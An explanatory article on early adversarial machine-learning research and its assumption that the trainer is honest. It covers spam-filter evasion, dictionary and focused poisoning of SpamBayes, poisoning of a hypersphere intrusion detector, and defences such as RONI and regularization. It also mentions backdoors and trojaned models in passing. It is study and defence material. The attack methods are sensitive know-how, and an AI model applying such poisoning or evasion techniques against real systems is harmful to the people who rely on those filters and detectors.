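# The trusted-learner assumption in early frameworks for attacks on machine learning, and where it failed

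## How did the first frameworks describe attacks on learning systems?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how systems that learn from data hold up when someone tries to make them fail. Its first frameworks appeared between 2004 and 2012, written mostly with spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. In these frameworks, the attacker supplies data for the finished system to judge and may also get some into the examples from which it learns. Whatever happens to the data, the defender controls the training algorithm, its settings and the resulting model. This can be called the trusted-learner assumption. It fairly described an organization that trained its own spam filter, but it fits less well where one party trains a model and another relies on it.

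### The vocabulary, with a spam filter as the example

A spam filter that learns starts from messages already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, called the training data. The learning algorithm, or training algorithm, is the procedure that turns these messages into a working filter, called the model. In a simple case, it counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The numbers it produces, such as a score for each word, are the model's parameters, or weights, and they determine how the filter treats the next message. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as how much evidence a word needs before its score moves away from neutral. "Learner" refers to both the training procedure and whoever runs it.

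In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) write a common form of the learning procedure as a minimization. From all the filters it can express, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of its errors on the training messages and λ times a measure of its complexity. The complexity term discourages filters that merely memorize the training messages. The minimization determines the filter's parameters, whereas λ is a hyperparameter, set beforehand.

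Fine-tuning and backdoors have no place in the early taxonomy, though both terms make sense for a filter. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. For example, a firm might take a filter trained on millions of people's mail and train it further on a few thousand of its own messages. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a filter with a backdoor might sort mail normally but pass any message with a certain nonsense word in the footer.

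### Attackers who leave the training data alone

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs. The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual words as if they occurred independently. The spammer rewrites messages before sending them, incurring a cost for each change and gaining something when a message gets through. The spammer's best strategy is therefore to make the lowest-cost changes that bring the message below the filter's threshold, unless they cost more than delivery is worth.

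In the simplest experiment, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for each spam message delivered, so it could add up to 20 words per message without a net loss. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Under the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer added words and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then changed the filter to account for the spammer's strategy. For each message that looks innocent, the new filter computes which spam messages the spammer would have disguised this way and adds their probability to the message's spam score. This reduced the number of missed spam messages to 93.

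That recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the spammer plays exactly the strategy the filter was adjusted for, and nobody has tampered with the training set. Dalvi and colleagues state the last of these explicitly. Barreno and colleagues later noted that if the spammer changes nothing, the adjusted filter misclassifies some messages that the original classified correctly.

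Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to a different assumption, that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker has only a test account behind the filter and can send messages to it to see which ones arrive. The filter is linear, meaning that it gives every word a weight and marks a message as spam if its weights sum to more than a threshold. The attacker can beat this filter without recovering all the weights. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that passes and lists its differences from the spam they want to send. They then shorten the list by removing one difference, or replacing two with one, whenever the resulting message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice as many differences from the original spam as the minimum needed to pass the filter.

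Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. When the attacker used a list of 1,000 common English words, the median successful run against naive Bayes took about 25,000 queries, or test messages, and ended with 34 changed words. A maximum entropy model, another linear filter, took about 10,000 queries and 12 changed words. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs, the attacker found no word that made a difference. In a companion paper on "good word" attacks, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers without any feedback could get half of the currently blocked spam past either type of filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

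### Three axes

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley considered attackers who get their own data into the training set, a possibility that Dalvi and colleagues had ruled out by assumption. They proposed a taxonomy of attacks with three axes, using an intrusion detector as the running example. The 2010 paper reworked the taxonomy around a spam filter.

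The first axis is influence. A causative attack influences learning through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits or probes the finished model, as the spammers of 2004 and 2005 both did. In every version of the definition, an attacker can influence training only through the data.

Attacks also differ in the security violation they cause. An integrity attack lets harmful input through, as when spam reaches the inbox (a false negative). An availability attack makes the system useless to its owner, usually because it blocks legitimate mail (a false positive). The 2006 paper counted both kinds of error towards an availability attack, while the 2010 paper emphasized false positives.

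The last axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few messages to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of messages. Barreno and colleagues describe it as a spectrum but count only its two ends, which gives eight classes of attack in all.

In their spam example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer first sends harmless mail containing the same words as a future campaign. Before sending the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer might send "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only single words as features cannot distinguish the two. If the filter's owner trains it on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the pitch is more likely to get through later. The attack depends on the owner retraining the filter before the campaign begins, and words that strongly indicate spam remain hard to make look legitimate.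 *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated an attack with this effect on a real filter, after which spam arrived in the victim's inbox.

In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends junk full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. The typical exploratory integrity attack disguises spam with synonyms or misspellings. In the Berkeley group's somewhat strained example of an exploratory availability attack, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. The group found few attacks of this last class on learning components, and suspected that attackers without access to training have easier ways to deny service.

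*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy to the original taxonomy as a third kind of security violation. In a privacy violation, the attacker uses the learner's responses to infer confidential information that went into training. For example, a spam filter's handling of certain keywords may reveal what its users write about and who they correspond with. Barreno and colleagues had raised that possibility in 2010 but left it as an open research question.

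### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Practitioners already had some evidence that polluted training mail damages spam filters. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discussed an experiment in which a poisoned filter became more likely to label messages as spam, and so blocked more legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described an attack whose sole purpose was to cause this kind of damage to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

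In their scenario, an organization trains SpamBayes on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly. The attacker can write any message body but cannot control the headers, and every attack message enters the training data labeled "spam". That label is correct because the messages are junk, so the attack works without anyone mislabeling a message.

An attack message is essentially a very long list of words that people use in ordinary correspondence. To see what it does, one needs the filter's arithmetic. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1 (strictly each token, since symbols and misspellings count too). Let p be the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and q the share of legitimate ones. The raw score is

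p / (p + q)

and a word equally common in both piles gets 0.5. The filter then pulls the raw score towards a preset value x, most strongly for words it has rarely seen. If N training messages contain the word, the final score is

(s × x + N × raw score) / (s + N)

where s sets the strength of the pull. Both x and s are hyperparameters, and the word scores are the parameters.

Suppose the training set holds 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and an attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all three words below. The word counts are invented for illustration, and the scores are calculated from them using the formula.

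| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estuary | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| agenda | 40 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| please | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The scores of rare words change the most, because a hundred new messages easily outweigh the little earlier evidence about them. Huang and colleagues point out that a rare word is less useful to the attacker in another way, since it is unlikely to occur in the next legitimate message. The attacker can get around this with a list of tens of thousands of words, because almost any message will contain some of them.

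SpamBayes scores a message using up to 150 of its words, those with individual scores furthest from 0.5. It combines these scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent significance tests, to produce H, which approaches 1 when the words point towards spam, and S, which approaches 1 when they point away from it. The message score is (1 + H − S) / 2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between.

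Under this arithmetic, raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, and adding one word to an attack message does not change another word's score. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. Nobody can send such a message, so Nelson and colleagues simulated it and tested two practical substitutes: the Aspell English dictionary (98,568 words) and the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts.

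Nelson and colleagues ran the attacks on mail from a public research corpus based on Enron's email. With 101 attack messages added to a training set of 10,000, or 1% of the total, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell list did less harm because it lacks the slang and misspellings of real correspondence. The simulated list of all words quickly made the filter classify every legitimate message as spam. They judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on once contamination reached 1%.

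The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues breaks down the losses for smaller training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% contamination is about ten emails.

| Attack at 1% contamination | Legitimate mail marked spam | Legitimate mail marked unsure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Aspell dictionary | 12% | 23% |
| Usenet list | 24% | 29% |
| All words (simulated) | 83% | 12% |

The "unsure" column matters almost as much as the other, because a user who has to read a folder of doubtful mail saves little time.

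Most of the damage came from how this particular filter weighs words, since contamination of 1% does not by itself force a learner to lose a third of legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues cite an older theorem by Kearns and Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. Such an attacker can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if β is at least ε / (1 + ε). For β = 1%, this puts only error rates of about 1% and below out of reach.

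The 1% figure also somewhat understates how much data the attack adds, because it counts messages, and attack messages are enormous. Nelson and colleagues calculated that at 2% contamination, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset. They did not explore how easily a person inspecting the training data would spot such mail.

A targeted version, the focused attack, needs far fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer could send junk email containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival firm, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets.

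They proposed a defence against both attacks called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small versions of the filter with and without each candidate message, compares their accuracy on mail with known labels, and discards candidates that do noticeable harm. In the 2010 tests it caught every dictionary message, and the filter again classified 95% of legitimate mail correctly. It did poorly against the focused attack, catching 7% of attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker guessed them all. The focused attack targets one future message, which the test mail may not resemble. The defence also raised training time by two orders of magnitude in its unoptimized form, and only a defender who runs the training can use it, because every check requires retraining the filter.

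## Which parts of training did those frameworks leave to the defender?

The defender controlled every part of training except the data. This premise is part of the Berkeley papers' model of an attack, but the papers do not name it, and "trusted-learner assumption" is a descriptive label. The premise is clearest in the formal game they use to analyse causative attacks.

### The game, move by move

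In the 2010 version of the game, Barreno and colleagues have the defender move first and the attacker second. The remaining steps are determined by computation and chance.

1. The defender chooses a procedure H, which takes a set of labelled messages and returns a filter. (This H is unrelated to the quantity H in SpamBayes's message score.)
2. The attacker chooses two procedures for shaping mail. A_T shapes the mail on which the filter will train, and A_E shapes the mail that the finished filter will have to judge.
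3. Chance draws a training set X from the mail that A_T has shaped.
4. Training computes the filter, f = H(X).
5. A_E, which may take both X and f into account, shapes the new mail, and f classifies a sample of it.
6. Each classification has a cost, which depends on the message, the filter's verdict and the correct label. The total decides how well each side has done.

In the dictionary attack, for example, A_T adds messages full of ordinary words, and A_E changes nothing because the attacker cannot influence the victim's legitimate mail. An exploratory attack follows the same steps without A_T.

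The attacker can influence f only through X. Both of the attacker's procedures return mail (strictly, a probability distribution over labelled messages). A_E may take the filter f as an input, but only H returns a filter. Huang and colleagues, who restated the game in 2011, therefore say the attacker has "indirect influence on f". In an exploratory attack the attacker has no influence on f, and Barreno and colleagues write that "the defender controls f".

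*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a doctoral thesis from the same group, divides the steps of the game into choices made by one of the players and neutral moves that neither controls. Training, step 4, is a neutral move because it offers nobody a choice. The learning algorithm H and the training data X determine the learned function f, and neither player can change the algorithm during training or edit the learned parameters afterwards.

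This arrangement hardly changed. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) had already set out the same game with a different letter for the procedure. The definition behind it dates from 2006, when Barreno and colleagues wrote that causative attacks "alter the training process through influence over the training data". The words "through influence over the training data" exclude an attacker who rewrites the training code, whom "alter the training process" alone could include. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of a later book, still described the adversary as someone who mistrains a learner by influencing its data.

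A definition like this limits what the group set out to study, but it does not imply that nobody could tamper with training. The group's estimates of what an attack requires and its proposals for stopping one rely on the same definition, so they hold only where it applies.

### What the defender's move includes

Choosing H involves much more than choosing an algorithm. As an example of the defender's move, Barreno and colleagues suggest a support vector machine "with a particular kernel, loss, regularization, and cross-validation plan". A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap on either side. The kernel is a function that measures how similar two messages are, and it determines what shapes the boundary can take. The loss penalizes errors on the training messages, and regularization penalizes complexity, with weight λ. For cross-validation,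 the defender holds back different parts of the training data in turn and tests candidate settings on them, which is a common way to choose λ.

Barreno and colleagues also count feature selection as an internal step of H. This step determines which properties of a message the filter uses, such as whether a word occurs, how often it occurs compared with ordinary language, or which short strings of characters the text contains. In SpamBayes, H would include the rule for splitting a message into tokens, the hyperparameters x and s, the limit of 150 words per message and the two thresholds.

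Labels are a partial exception. The 2010 paper assumes that the learner can get the true labels, for instance by having people sort the training mail or by watching what a suspicious file does on a test machine. An attacker may still trick a user into mislabelling something. Huang and colleagues thought users might mistake a scrambled legitimate message for spam but would rarely make the opposite mistake, and they designed their attacks on SpamBayes accordingly.

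Nelson considers how someone could attack each phase of learning in a simple spam filter. In every case, the attacker finds out how the phase works and then sends mail designed to exploit it.

| Phase | What the defender does | How the attacker exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Records facts such as the length of the subject line | Sends spam with the same measurements as normal mail |
| Feature selection | Keeps the ten features most frequent in spam | Sends spam that looks normal on those ten, or plants misleading features in training mail |
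| Choice of model | Uses naive Bayes | Finds messages that a linear boundary cannot sort correctly |
| Training | Counts how often features occur in each class | Sends spam with misleading features for the filter to learn |
| Prediction | Marks messages above a threshold probability as spam | Probes the filter for spam that gets through |

No attacker in this table changes the list of measurements, the choice of model or the counts themselves. Even the insider, whom Nelson leaves for later work, attacks by altering legitimate examples, which outsiders usually cannot do.

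### Knowing the filter and changing it

The attacker in these papers has a lot of read access, meaning knowledge of the algorithm or the parameters, but less write access, meaning the ability to change them.

Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on secrets its owner cannot realistically keep, Huang and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm. This was true for SpamBayes, because anyone could download its source code. They are more willing to treat features and training data as secret, but they warn that many features are standard for their task. For example, someone attacking a text filter will guess that it uses words as features.

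An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the training data can run the training independently and obtain an exact copy of f. Only a secret random element in the training could prevent this, and Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantee that such randomness provides. In the 2010 game, the best-informed attacker has X and f from the start. This attacker can test any number of messages on the copy of f before sending one, but editing the copy does not change the defender's filter.

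| Part of the system | Can the attacker know it? | Can the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and its settings (H) | The algorithm, by default | No |
| Features | Often | No |
| Training data (X) | Partly or completely | Yes, usually a limited share |
| Training labels | Often | Sometimes, by tricking whoever assigns them |
| Finished filter (f) | By probing it, or completely in the strongest case | Only through X |

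The two kinds of access differ most in a study of network traffic that Huang and colleagues describe. The detector used principal component analysis to find a few patterns that accounted for most of the variation in traffic across a network's links, and it raised an alarm when traffic departed from those patterns. The attacker planned to flood one route through the network and prepared by sending extra traffic along it while the detector was training. As a result, the detector learned to treat large swings on that route as normal.

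The best-informed attacker in the study knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know. Even this attacker could only add traffic. The group ruled out delaying or discarding other people's traffic and falsifying the measurements that reached the detector, partly because the attacker wanted to stay unnoticed. Even within these limits, a more realistic attacker, who saw only the link where the extra traffic entered the network, increased average traffic by 10% and raised the share of later floods that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%.

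### "Complete control" over a hypersphere

The most powerful attacker in these papers is in the 2006 paper, where Barreno and colleagues analyse a simple intrusion detector. They give the adversary "complete control", meaning that the attacker knows the algorithm, its features and its current state, and supplies every training point. Nelson, whose master's thesis was the source of the analysis, later called this attacker omnipotent.

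The detector treats each network event as a point in space, with one dimension for each measurement. It draws a sphere of fixed radius R (a hypersphere in more than three dimensions) around the mean of its training points, and classifies points inside as normal and points outside as anomalies. The detector retrains in rounds. It adds a new point to the training set only if the point falls inside the current sphere, and it never discards an old one. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that lies well outside the sphere.

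The best strategy is to place each new point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts the point, which then pulls the mean as far as any acceptable point can. If the training set already has k − 1 points, the new one makes k, and the mean moves by R/k. The analysis starts without any honest data, so the first point moves the centre a full radius, the second moves it half a radius and the third a third. After M rounds with one point each, the centre has moved

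R × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

The sum in brackets is the M-th harmonic number, which grows without limit but very slowly. Nelson showed that the problem is equivalent to stacking blocks of length 2R so that they extend as far as possible over an edge. Moving the centre 2 radii takes 4 points, moving it 5 radii takes 83, and moving it 10 radii takes 12,367.

Barreno and colleagues give a simpler lower bound. The attacker needs at least e^(D−1) points to move the centre by D radii, however many rounds the attack lasts. That is about 55 points for 5 radii and 8,103 for 10. The number actually needed is about one and a half times as high at these distances, because the bound assumes the attacker can place fractions of a point.

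An attacker with fewer rounds needs more points. Moving the centre 5 radii in only six rounds takes 3,125 points, with the running total going from 1 to 5, 25, 125, 625 and finally 3,125. The first round moves the centre one radius, and each of the other five moves it four fifths of a radius. Honest data also increases the number of points needed. If N honest points are in place before the attack, the bound becomes N × (e^D − 1).

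| Distance moved (radii) | Points needed, one per round, no honest data | Lower bound, no honest data | Lower bound, 100 honest points at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 172 |
| 5 | 83 | 55 | 14,741 |
| 10 | 12,367 | 8,103 | 2,202,547 |

Barreno and colleagues describe the situation without honest data as "complete control of the learner's training". But the attacker doesn't control the detector's learning rules, and those rules are why the attacks in the table need so many points. If the detector kept only the points from the latest round, each new point would move the centre a full radius, and moving it 10 radii would take 10 points instead of 12,367. If the detector instead added every point to the training set, including those outside the sphere, the attacker would need only one point, placed far enough away, because one extreme value can move a mean any distance.

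The rule of keeping all old data has a drawback for the defender too. Huang and colleagues point out that the detector adapts less and less to legitimate changes in traffic as its training set grows. The defender therefore has to decide how much adaptability to give up for security, and in the 2006 analysis the attacker cannot influence that decision.

An attacker with write access to the detector would not need this calculation. They could move the stored centre to the target's position, and the detector would accept the intrusion at once. That edit would last until the next retraining recomputed the mean. Changing the radius R would last longer, because training never adjusts it. Setting it to 6R would admit a target 5 radii beyond the original edge. A target 10 radii beyond it would also take only one edit, and the edit would leave no suspicious points in the training data.

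### Defences that depend on running the training

The group's defences against causative attacks are all steps the defender takes during training. Kearns and Li's theorem also covers only attackers who act through the data. An attacker who controls about 9.1% of the training examples can in general prevent the defender from reaching an error rate of 10% or lower, whichever algorithm the defender picks.

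In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues propose regularization against every kind of causative attack, although they call their ideas about defences speculative. Regularization penalizes complexity, which smooths the model and removes irregularities that an attacker might exploit. The penalty can also encode what the defender believed before seeing the data, which reduces the influence of the data and of anyone who tampered with it.

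SpamBayes has a setting of this kind, s, which controls how strongly the filter pulls a word's score towards the preset value x. With the invented counts used earlier for the dictionary attack, the rare word "estuary" had a raw score of 0.98 after the attack. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, its final score is also 0.98. If the defender raises s to 1,000, the score drops to 0.54, and the attack on this word has almost no effect. But the filter also learns less from honest mail. With the counts from before the attack, "agenda" scores 0.21 when s is 1, which is fairly clear evidence of legitimate mail, but 0.49 when s is 1,000, which is almost no evidence either way. Barreno and colleagues make the general point that the more a learner relies on prior knowledge, the harder it is to mislead and the less it can adapt.

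The defence works only if the defender sets s and x. An attacker who could set x to 1 and s to a million would push the score of every word in that example to nearly 1, and the filter would mark all mail as spam. The attacker would get the same result as the simulated dictionary attack with every possible word, without sending any messages.

Another approach, from robust statistics, is to choose a procedure that a few bad data points cannot move very far. One measure of this is the breakdown point, the share of contaminated data at which an attacker can push the result anywhere. One bad value is enough to do this to a mean, while a median requires about half the values to be bad. Huang and colleagues applied this approach to the traffic detector. They replaced its standard principal component analysis with a version that measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which outliers affect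 much less, and changed the rule for setting the alarm threshold. They report that the new detector substantially reduced the effect of the attacker's extra traffic. A defender can make this change only if they are free to replace the algorithm.

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) requires even more work from the defender, who must retrain the filter for every check. In the 2010 experiments, Barreno and colleagues started from an inbox of about 1,000 messages. They set 50 aside for calibration and drew three pairs of sets from the rest, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz. They then added each candidate message to the training sets and measured the change in how many quiz messages the filter classified correctly. They rejected the candidate if the change, for either spam or legitimate mail, was more than three standard deviations below the median change for the calibration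 messages.

| Training mail | Legitimate mail classified correctly without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 95% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 95% |
| All words (simulated) | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused attack, half the words guessed (target messages only) | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused attack, all words guessed (target messages only) | 0% | 21% |

Without an attack, RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. This lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail by two percentage points but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suspect that training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good. They also warn that RONI may slow learning, because a new type of spam can appear harmful when the filter hasn't been trained on anything like it.

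These results against the dictionary attack are excellent, but RONI requires the defender to have an initial inbox to measure against, quiz messages with correct labels, and control over what goes into the training set. It checks messages rather than the filter's parameters, so it would miss any change someone made to the filter after the screening.

All these defences assume that a substantial part of the training data is uncontaminated. Nelson calls learning against an unlimited adversary futile. In the 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues write that if the attacker has arbitrary control over 100% of the training data, it is hard to see how the learner can learn anything useful. They add that some strategies can still make the attacker's task harder, and they describe one, online prediction with experts.

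Here the defender runs several filters, called experts, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. The attacker may choose all the mail and change tactics every round. The defender measures success by regret, which is the combined filter's total loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best overall. In some versions of this game, certain weighting rules make the average regret per round approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The combined filter then does almost as well as the best expert, although nobody knew in advance which one that would be.

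The guarantee depends on how good the experts are. If the best expert misclassifies 30% of the attacker's mail, the combined filter may misclassify about 30% too. The guarantee also depends on the defender applying the weighting rule faithfully, because an attacker who could change the weights would give all the weight to the worst expert.

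## Why was the trainer assumed honest, and who doubted it?

The trainer was probably assumed honest mainly because whoever trained the filter also depended on it. This is an inference from the systems the Berkeley papers studied, since the papers do not argue for trusting the trainer. They do record doubts about the people who label mail, and researchers in other fields had already questioned whether the party doing the computing can be trusted.

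### The trainer was also the victim

Nelson considers two typical users of SpamBayes, an organization like the one in the dictionary attack and an individual with a personal inbox. He uses "user" and "victim" interchangeably for both. Whoever trains the filter suffers when it fails, and so has no obvious reason to sabotage it.

The group's other systems had the same arrangement. Nelson became interested in attacks on learning partly through his work on a virus detector, which checked mail leaving an organization's own computers and held suspicious messages for an administrator. A network operator would have used the traffic detector to monitor its own links.

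Training also took little computing power. SpamBayes mostly counts words, and the traffic detector used only 54 measurements, one for each link in the network. An organization could presumably train either one on its own machines without hiring anyone.

Ordinary computer security already dealt with some of the attacks that the taxonomy leaves out. An intruder who could edit the word scores on a mail server could probably also read or delete the mail, and would have little need to attack the learning. Nelson lists code injection and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a computer than one should have) among security's traditional concerns. In his view, attacks on learning systems differ because they exploit the system's ability to adapt. Ordinary security would then be responsible for protecting the training program and the stored model.

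Nelson's guidelines can support either assuming an honest trainer or doubting one. He writes that an analysis should not place unreasonable limits on the adversary, because designers often underestimate attackers. But he also writes that studying an adversary without limits reveals little about realistic attacks. An attacker who can set every word score has almost no limits, since they can write the filter they want.

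### What an outsider could do with a copy

Anyone could download SpamBayes, alter it and train it on whatever they liked. This did no harm to anyone else. A spam filter only sorts the messages it receives, so an altered private copy affects only its owner's mail. (An altered language model is different, because it can produce harmful text for whoever runs it.)

An attacker with a copy of a classifier could test messages on it offline. Barreno and colleagues discuss this risk for intrusion detectors in their 2006 paper. If each organization trains its own detector, the detector has little normal traffic to learn from and cannot learn about a new intrusion before it arrives. A detector trained on many organizations' data adapts faster. But if its classification function is public, an attacker can test an intrusion against it in advance, and any intrusion that passes will also pass at every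 site that uses the same function.

Here the paper comes close to separating the trainer from the user. Every organization that installs the shared detector has to trust whoever pooled the data and trained it. Barreno and colleagues cite SpamAssassin, another spam filter, as an existing system that balanced shared and local training. They ask what an attacker could learn from a shared classifier, but not whether its supplier might have tampered with it.

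They do suggest a check that would work on a detector from any source. After training, the defender tests the detector on known intrusions and variants of them, and treats an unusually high number of misses as a sign of compromise. This could expose crude sabotage, but it would miss a backdoor unless one of the test cases contained the trigger.

Huang and colleagues even discuss publishing a model's parameters. In one method, the defender trains a linear support vector machine and adds random noise to its weights before releasing them. The aim is differential privacy, which limits how much the published result can depend on any one training record. If D₁ and D₂ are datasets that differ in one record, and M is the randomized training procedure, then for every possible result t

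log( Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ) ≤ ε

Huang and colleagues consider what someone might infer from a model's weights, but not what someone might do by changing them. Leaving this out is reasonable when the model is a spam filter.

### Dishonest users and insiders

The group was more suspicious of labels. Huang and colleagues found it hard to believe that the individuals and small organizations using SpamBayes would deliberately mislabel their own mail, but a footnote makes an exception for web-based mail services, where many users may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. For example, a spammer could open accounts, send spam to them and mark it as legitimate. The service would still run the training, but some of the labels would come from attackers.

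An experiment in Nelson's thesis suggests how much damage such labels could do. In his "pseudospam" attack, the attacker sends harmless-looking messages with headers like those of their future spam, and the filter trains on them as legitimate mail. When the attacker controlled less than 10% of the training data, the victim saw almost 90% of the target spam. Nelson found this attack less plausible than the dictionary attack because it relies on users mistaking the messages for legitimate mail. Malicious webmail users could label them as legitimate on purpose. But 10% of a large service's training data is far more mail than 10% of the 10,000-message inbox in the experiment.

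Huang and colleagues call malicious webmail users a type of insider threat and leave them to future work. Like insiders who alter legitimate examples, these users act only through the data. The paper does not mention an employee who changes the hyperparameters, edits the training code or replaces the finished model.

### Earlier and parallel doubts

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how an attacker could use a trusted tool against its users in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, which turns the source code people write into a program a computer can run. The attacker alters the compiler so that it recognizes the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password that the attacker knows. The compiler also recognizes its own source code, and adds both changes to every new compiler it builds. The attacker can then delete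 the changes from the compiler's source code, and they will persist in each new version. Anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong.

Thompson's warning applied to SpamBayes too, because people who trained it on their own machines were still running code that others had written. Neither the 2006 paper nor the 2011 paper cites the lecture, probably because a corrupt compiler threatens every kind of program, while the taxonomy was about weaknesses that come from learning. But training turns data into parameters much as a compiler turns source code into a program, and inspecting the data does not reveal what a dishonest trainer did to the parameters.

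Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas were concerned with confidentiality. In their *Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2000), two organizations want to train a decision tree, a model that classifies cases through a series of questions, on their combined records without showing those records to each other. Lindell and Pinkas designed a protocol that lets the two compute the tree together and learn nothing about each other's data beyond what the tree implies. Its guarantee covers "semi-honest" parties, who may try to learn from the messages they receive but follow every step correctly. The protocol therefore protects the records from a curious partner but assumes that the partner trains honestly.

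Cryptographers also had general methods for dealing with partners who cheat, though these required much more computing. With them, a cheating partner can still supply false records or stop early, but cannot secretly alter the computation. A dishonest partner would then be roughly the kind of attacker the Berkeley papers studied, one who acts through the data.

Huang and colleagues do mention work of this kind in another footnote of the 2011 paper. They describe it as research on training with untrusted third parties, for example through cloud computing, and call it "orthogonal" to their own discussion of privacy. The problem they describe is that the data's owner must share the data with those parties. They do not mention that a third party running the training could return an altered model.

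Arturo Geigel came closer to distrusting the trainer in *Neural Network Trojan* (2013). In his attack, the attacker trains a neural network on a compromised dataset so that its weights encode a malicious program alongside the intended task, and also modifies the code that uses the network. A particular input then triggers the program. The paper appeared too late to influence the taxonomies of 2006 to 2011, and its attack would not have fitted their definition of a causative attack, because the attacker changes code as well as data.

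### How the assumption passed to later work

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the algorithm and the training data but can only add new data points. They admit that this much knowledge is generally unrealistic. They justify the restriction to adding data by noting that attackers usually cannot get into an existing training database but can often supply new examples, for instance to a website that collects malware.

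The attacker copies a data point from one class, gives it the other class's label and then adjusts it to do as much damage as possible. The measure of damage is the hinge loss on a separate set of m labelled points:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)), summed over k = 1 to m

Here x_c is the attack point, y_k is the correct label of point x_k (+1 or −1), and f(x_k) is the score that the support vector machine gives x_k after training with x_c included. The sum L grows when the machine gets points wrong or only barely right. At each step, the attacker updates their own copy of the machine, works out which small change to x_c would increase L fastest, and makes that change. They stop when L hardly increases any more.

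The test task was to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, after training on 100 images. In the example runs, a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker may retrain the copy of the model many times but cannot influence how the defender trains the real model.

In their conclusion, Biggio and colleagues say it may be unrealistic to let the attacker choose the added point's label when labels come only from "trusted sources such as humans", as with a spam filter that learns from its users' decisions. They do not raise the possibility that the trainer is dishonest.

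*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) turned the earlier ideas into a general method for testing classifiers. It describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge can include the learning algorithm and the classifier's parameters, but capability is defined as control over training and testing data. In the paper's spam example, the attacker knows the weight of every word but does not change the weights the defender trained. The attacker instead disguises each message by adding or obscuring the words that matter most. All the spam got through with 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the classifier.

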